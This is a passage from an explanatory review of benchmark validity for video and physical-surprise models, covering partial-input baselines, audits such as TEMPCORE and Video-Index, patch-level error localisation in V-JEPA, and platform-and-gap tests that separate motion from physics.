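The simplest check is whether a model can still answer without information that the task should require. *TimeBlind* applies this check to 600 pairs of short videos. Both videos in a pair show the same people and objects, but events unfold differently. For example, a person shakes a cup in one video and holds it still in the other. Each pair has two questions, and the right answer to each differs between the videos. A model solves a pair only if it answers both questions correctly for both videos, which would happen one time in 16 by random guessing.

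The researchers gave GPT-5, then one of the strongest models, the full videos at one frame per second, and then three reduced versions.

| What GPT-5 received | Pairs solved (%) | Single answers right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full video | 46.3 | 77.3 |
| Question and one random frame | 4.5 | 52.2 |
| Question and shuffled frames | 3.0 | 49.6 |
| Question only | 1.5 | 47.3 |
| Guessing | 6.3 | 50.0 |

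The reduced versions score below guessing because of how the test is built. Without a video, the model receives the same question twice. If it gives the same answer both times, it is right about one video and wrong about the other, so it can solve a pair only if its answers vary between tries.

The results are good evidence that GPT-5 didn't get its 46.3% from the wording of the questions or from a typical frame. But a random frame is a weak test if one particular frame reveals the answer, as the last frame did in CATER. For example, a video of someone opening a door ends with the door open, and a random frame from an eight-second clip will usually not show that. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) points out a similar problem in TempCompass, another video test, where the first frame can show which of two events comes first.

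As with the stars and moons, a cue can also be spread over several parts of the input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an example from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They added a meaningless code word to each sentence and chose the code words to match the right answer:

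| Code word in first sentence | B in second sentence | D in second sentence | F in second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follows | Neither | Contradicts |
| C | Contradicts | Follows | Neither |
| E | Neither | Contradicts | Follows |

Each code word occurs with all three answers, so the code word in one sentence doesn't help a model predict the answer. Given both sentences, the model can look up the answer from the two code words without using the meaning of either sentence.

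The original data contained a milder case. A model that read only the second sentence got 70.1% right. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, solving 15% of the remaining questions. For example, the word "camera" helped the model classify "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, apparently because children in the training sentences tend to smile at cameras.

Something similar could happen in a rendered test. Suppose a drifting cloud jumps slightly wherever the designers join two films to make an impossible event. No single frame shows the jump, shuffling the frames hides it among other changes, and the question doesn't mention clouds. Models would score at chance on all three reduced versions, but a model that detected the jump in the full version could get everything right.

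### How the question is put

A no-video baseline can also fail because of its instructions. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on three image benchmarks without the images. The model scored lower on all three when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when simply asked the question. When simply asked the question, models often described an image that didn't exist and answered from that description. A designer who tests only with an instruction to guess may therefore underestimate how much the text reveals about the answers.

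Across six benchmarks, including two video ones, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy without any images. Guessing explains part of this. On yes-or-no questions, for example, a model that normally scores 75% would keep two thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random. But guessing can't explain another result from the same study. A small text-only model, trained on questions about chest X-rays without the X-rays, outperformed all the leading models and radiologists on new questions. Training a model on the reduced input is a stricter check than testing an existing model on it.

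Removing the questions that models can answer without the image can push their scores below chance. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly this way, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. On what remained of MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five answer options, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, less than the 20% expected from random guessing. The filter had removed the questions GPT-5.1 guessed correctly from the text alone and kept those it guessed wrong. Scores on a test filtered this way can help compare the models involved, but they don't measure how well each one interprets images.

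### Audits of existing video tests

In *TEMPCORE*, Ok and Lee (2026) checked six widely used video tests with eight small models. A separate network rated how well each frame matched the question and its correct answer. Each model then answered once with the 32 best-matching frames and once with the 32 worst. A question counted as sensitive to the choice of frames if the models' average accuracy differed by more than 15 points between the two sets, which requires a net change in at least two models. Ok and Lee also replaced the video with plain grey images and set aside the questions that at least half the models still got right.

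| Test | Answerable without the video (%) | Needs the video and depends on the frames (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MVBench | 33.4 | 5.5 |
| NExTQA | 37.0 | 7.3 |
| EgoSchema | 20.2 | 19.2 |
| LongVideoBench | 36.6 | 19.5 |
| Video-MME | 31.3 | 25.6 |
| MLVU | 35.6 | 31.0 |

Ok and Lee describe dependence on the choice of frames as necessary for temporal reasoning but not sufficient. In short clips, it may not be necessary. A 12-second shell game would probably count as insensitive, because their method selects two sets of frames, each spread over the whole clip, and either set would show every swap. They acknowledge that their measure can miss questions about order or duration. MVBench and NExTQA use short videos, so their low figures are weaker evidence of a flaw than they look.

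The largest audit so far, *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers 115 tests. It ran a series of "attackers" on up to 300 questions from each test, starting with models given only the answer options and adding more of the input step by step. A test counted as broken if an attacker came within five percentage points of the accuracy that Gemini 3.5 Flash reached with the ordinary video. Attackers given no frames broke 35 tests. Another 27 broke when the attackers received one frame or written captions, and 15 more when they received shuffled frames or a tenth of the video, which left 38 unbroken.

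On the 51 tests where Song and colleagues compared shuffled with ordered videos, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy after shuffling. The questions may not depend on order, or the models may make little use of it, in which case a stronger model might lose more accuracy.

They also propose subtracting the best attacker's result from a model's score:

s − c − ε,

where s is the model's accuracy, c is the accuracy of guessing, and ε is how far the best attacker exceeds guessing. Since c cancels out, this is simply the model's accuracy minus the best attacker's. For GPT-5 on *TimeBlind*, it is 77.3 − 52.2, or about 25 points. For the best network in the original CATER study, it is slightly negative. Song and colleagues note that a positive result rules out only the shortcuts tested.

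Even when shuffling the frames lowers a model's score, it doesn't show how the model works out their order. A model can compare the pictures or use the position number that its software attaches to each frame. To test which one models use, Rahman played frames in reverse, kept their original numbers, and asked which way things were moving. With ordinary numbering, the 8-billion-parameter version of Molmo2 named the direction shown in the reversed film 60% of the time. With the original numbers, it named that direction 8% of the time and the direction in the original film 67% of the time. Qwen3-VL mostly used the pictures, naming the direction shown 65% of the time and the original direction 5%.

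On TempCompass, the two models gain about equally from seeing a full video instead of one frame, so the usual baselines don't distinguish them. Using the numbers is legitimate, because they are normally correct. But the two models would fail in different circumstances, and finding this out requires access to their internal workings.

### Locating the surprise

One can check whether a model relied on irrelevant parts of the screen by looking at where its prediction errors occur. A surprise score alone can't show this, because it usually combines errors from the whole picture and many frames into one number.

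Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, do this for V-JEPA, which divides a video into small square patches that each last two frames. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a possible video and its impossible partner, and find the first frame in which the outlines of the relevant object differ.
2. In that frame and every later one, mark the pixels where the two outlines don't coincide. If a ball has vanished, these are the pixels it should fill.
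3. Mark every patch that overlaps these pixels.
4. Subtract the prediction error for the possible video from the error for the impossible one, once as an average over all the patches and once over the marked patches only. A positive result counts as correct.

The two averages can easily give different results, because the marked patches are often a small part of the picture. V-JEPA divides each frame into 196 patches. If a missing ball covers four of them and raises the error there by 0.05, the whole-frame average rises by only 0.001. A slightly lower error in the other 192 patches, perhaps from a shadow or a moving background, can cancel that rise.

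Xu and Cai compared the two measures on 150 pairs from the test that Piloto and colleagues built for PLATO. They used a V-JEPA network early in its training on BabyView, a collection of recordings from cameras worn by infants and young children.

| | Right over the whole picture | Wrong over the whole picture |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the marked patches | 47 | 24 |
| Wrong in the marked patches | 19 | 60 |

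The model got 66 pairs right by the usual measure. In 19 of these (29%), the error in the marked patches alone would have given the wrong answer, so errors elsewhere in the picture produced the correct one. In another 24 pairs, the model responded correctly at the violation, but errors elsewhere outweighed that response and made the answer wrong.

These counts show that the two measures can disagree, but the model was right on only 44% of pairs by the usual measure and 47% by the local one. Both results are consistent with guessing, so there was little success to explain. The measures agreed on about 89% of pairs before any training and again at the end, when accuracy was still near 50%, so agreement alone is not evidence of skill.

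The V-JEPA network that Su and colleagues had trained on children's head-camera recordings scored about 80% on continuity when the whole picture counted, but 54% when only the marked patches did. Much of its success therefore came from places where the violation wasn't visible, which the randomisation in IntPhys was meant to prevent. A larger V-JEPA model, trained on about two million videos, rose from about 68% to 73% with the same restriction, so its score did reflect what happened at the violation. If the 150 pairs are spread evenly over the test's five principles, each of these percentages is based on only 30 pairs.

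An error outside the marked patches can still be relevant. When a ball vanishes, its shadow vanishes too, and the shadow may lie outside the ball's outline. V-JEPA also uses information from across the picture to represent each patch, so a change in one place can affect the errors in another.

Errors inside the marked patches can mislead too. In one IntPhys pair, three models had a larger error there for the possible video than for the impossible one. Xu and Cai suggest, but haven't tested, that this was because only the possible video showed a moving object in those patches. Empty floor may be easier to predict than a moving ball, even if the ball should be there.

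### Changing the physics separately

Two matched videos that share every frame up to the decisive moment can still differ in motion as well as in physical plausibility, for example if a ball stops in one and keeps falling in the other. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, built a test in which the same motion is possible in one setting and impossible in the other. A ball falls towards a small platform that is either solid or has a gap under the ball. It then either stops at the height of the platform or falls past it.

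| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Gap | Impossible | Possible |

The test used 256 configurations generated with Kubric, which varied the ball's size and starting position, the moment it reached the platform, the camera and the colours. Each configuration included all four cases, and each case had three versions: one with the original colours, one with all colours shifted throughout the video, and one with the shift starting partway through. This made 3,072 videos. V-JEPA 2 received the first second of each, before the ball reached the platform, and predicted the next three seconds.

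The model's average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether over the gap or over the solid platform. The difference was 0.0069 over the gap, where stopping is impossible, and 0.0067 over the platform, where it is possible. Shifting the colours throughout the video didn't change this pattern.

A rough calculation separates the effect of motion from that of physics. Suppose that stopping adds m to the error and breaking a physical law adds p. The error for stopping should then exceed the error for falling by

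- m − p over the platform, where falling breaks the law
- m + p over the gap, where stopping breaks it.

With the measured differences of 0.00673 and 0.00691, m is 0.00682 and p is 0.00009, so stopping mattered almost 80 times as much as breaking the law. With the colours shifted throughout, p is −0.00017. Both values of p are well within the range of chance. The calculation assumes that the two effects add together and that the gap doesn't change the effect of stopping in some other way, for instance through different shadows. One possible explanation is that the model predicts that a moving object will keep moving, and that what lies underneath has little effect on this prediction.

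Matched pairs from a single setting would have missed this. A test that used only the gap would have suggested that V-JEPA 2 has learned that unsupported objects fall, while one that used only the platform would have suggested that it has learned the opposite. In a set of four like those in IntPhys, the two results would cancel out and give a score near 50%. That looks like guessing, even though the model is responding very consistently to something in the scenes. One has to report the settings separately to see what it is responding to.

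The effect matters to anyone who wants to use surprise to flag impossible events in single videos. Hristov and colleagues chose the error threshold that worked best on 24 other configurations and applied it to the 256. The table shows the results with the original colours. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of possible videos that are not flagged and the share of impossible videos that are.

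| | Possible videos flagged (%) | Impossible videos missed (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 100 | 45.7 | 27.1 |
| Gap | 37.9 | 0.8 | 80.7 |
| Both | 69.0 | 23.2 | 53.9 |

The threshold flagged every video where the ball landed on a solid platform and stayed there. Grouping the same results by motion shows that it flagged 99.6% of the stops and 46% of the falls. If used to detect stopping, it would have a balanced accuracy of about 77%.

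### Changes of colour

Appearance can affect prediction error in the same way. In another experiment, Hristov and colleagues tested two models that predict the camera image that follows a given action. Giving DINO-WM the wrong action raised its error by 0.003, while changing an object's colour raised it by 0.050, although the two changes altered the picture by about the same amount. For JEPA-WM, the increases were 0.003 and 0.017. Both models use the same network to encode images, so they are not independent evidence.

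*LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a similar test of a model that also learns from actions. In some videos an object suddenly changed colour, and in others it jumped to a random place. The jumps consistently produced more surprise than the unaltered videos. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) later compared this model with the newer Fork-JEPA on 100 matched events in each of three simulated tasks. In the TwoRoom task, a jump produced 7.5 times as much surprise as a colour change in Fork-JEPA, but only 1.3 times as much in the older model. In the other two tasks, the ratios were 3.4 and 3.0 for Fork-JEPA, compared with 2.5 and 1.9 for the older model.

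A higher ratio isn't necessarily better, because real objects don't suddenly change colour. Giving an object a different colour from the start and keeping it constant breaks no rule, so it makes a cleaner control.

### What each check can catch

The three checks detect different problems, and each can miss what another would find.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Removing part of the input | The wording, a single frame or unordered frames are enough | Any cue that appears only in the complete video |
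| Locating the error | Errors away from the violation decided the result | A response to the right place for the wrong reason |
| Changing physics separately | The score follows motion or colour instead of physics | Any cue that the designer didn't vary |

None of the input-removal baselines would detect the jumping cloud, but locating the error would, because the cloud is far from the violation. The model's preference for falling to stopping is harder to detect this way. In a video where the ball stops over a gap, the extra error would probably lie on the ball itself, where the violation is visible. Only the comparison with a solid platform shows that the model would have reacted in the same way to a physically possible stop.

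The checks also differ in what they require. Anyone who can question a model can remove part of its input. Locating the error requires an outline of each object and the model's prediction error for each patch, which companies don't provide for models like GPT-5. A scene generator supplies the outlines automatically, but for IntPhys 2 Xu and Cai had to produce them with a separate segmentation tool. The platform-and-gap design needs a generator or careful filming, but it would also work with a model that answers in words, since one could ask it whether each video is possible.

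So far, the evidence from the newer checks comes from few models and scenes. Xu and Cai tested four models, all versions of V-JEPA, and the platform-and-gap result comes from one version of V-JEPA 2. The 256 configurations in that test all vary a single design, so they measure the effect precisely for that scene but provide little evidence about others. A ball rolling towards either a wall or an open doorway would be a useful second design, because stopping would again obey the laws of physics in one setting but not in the other.
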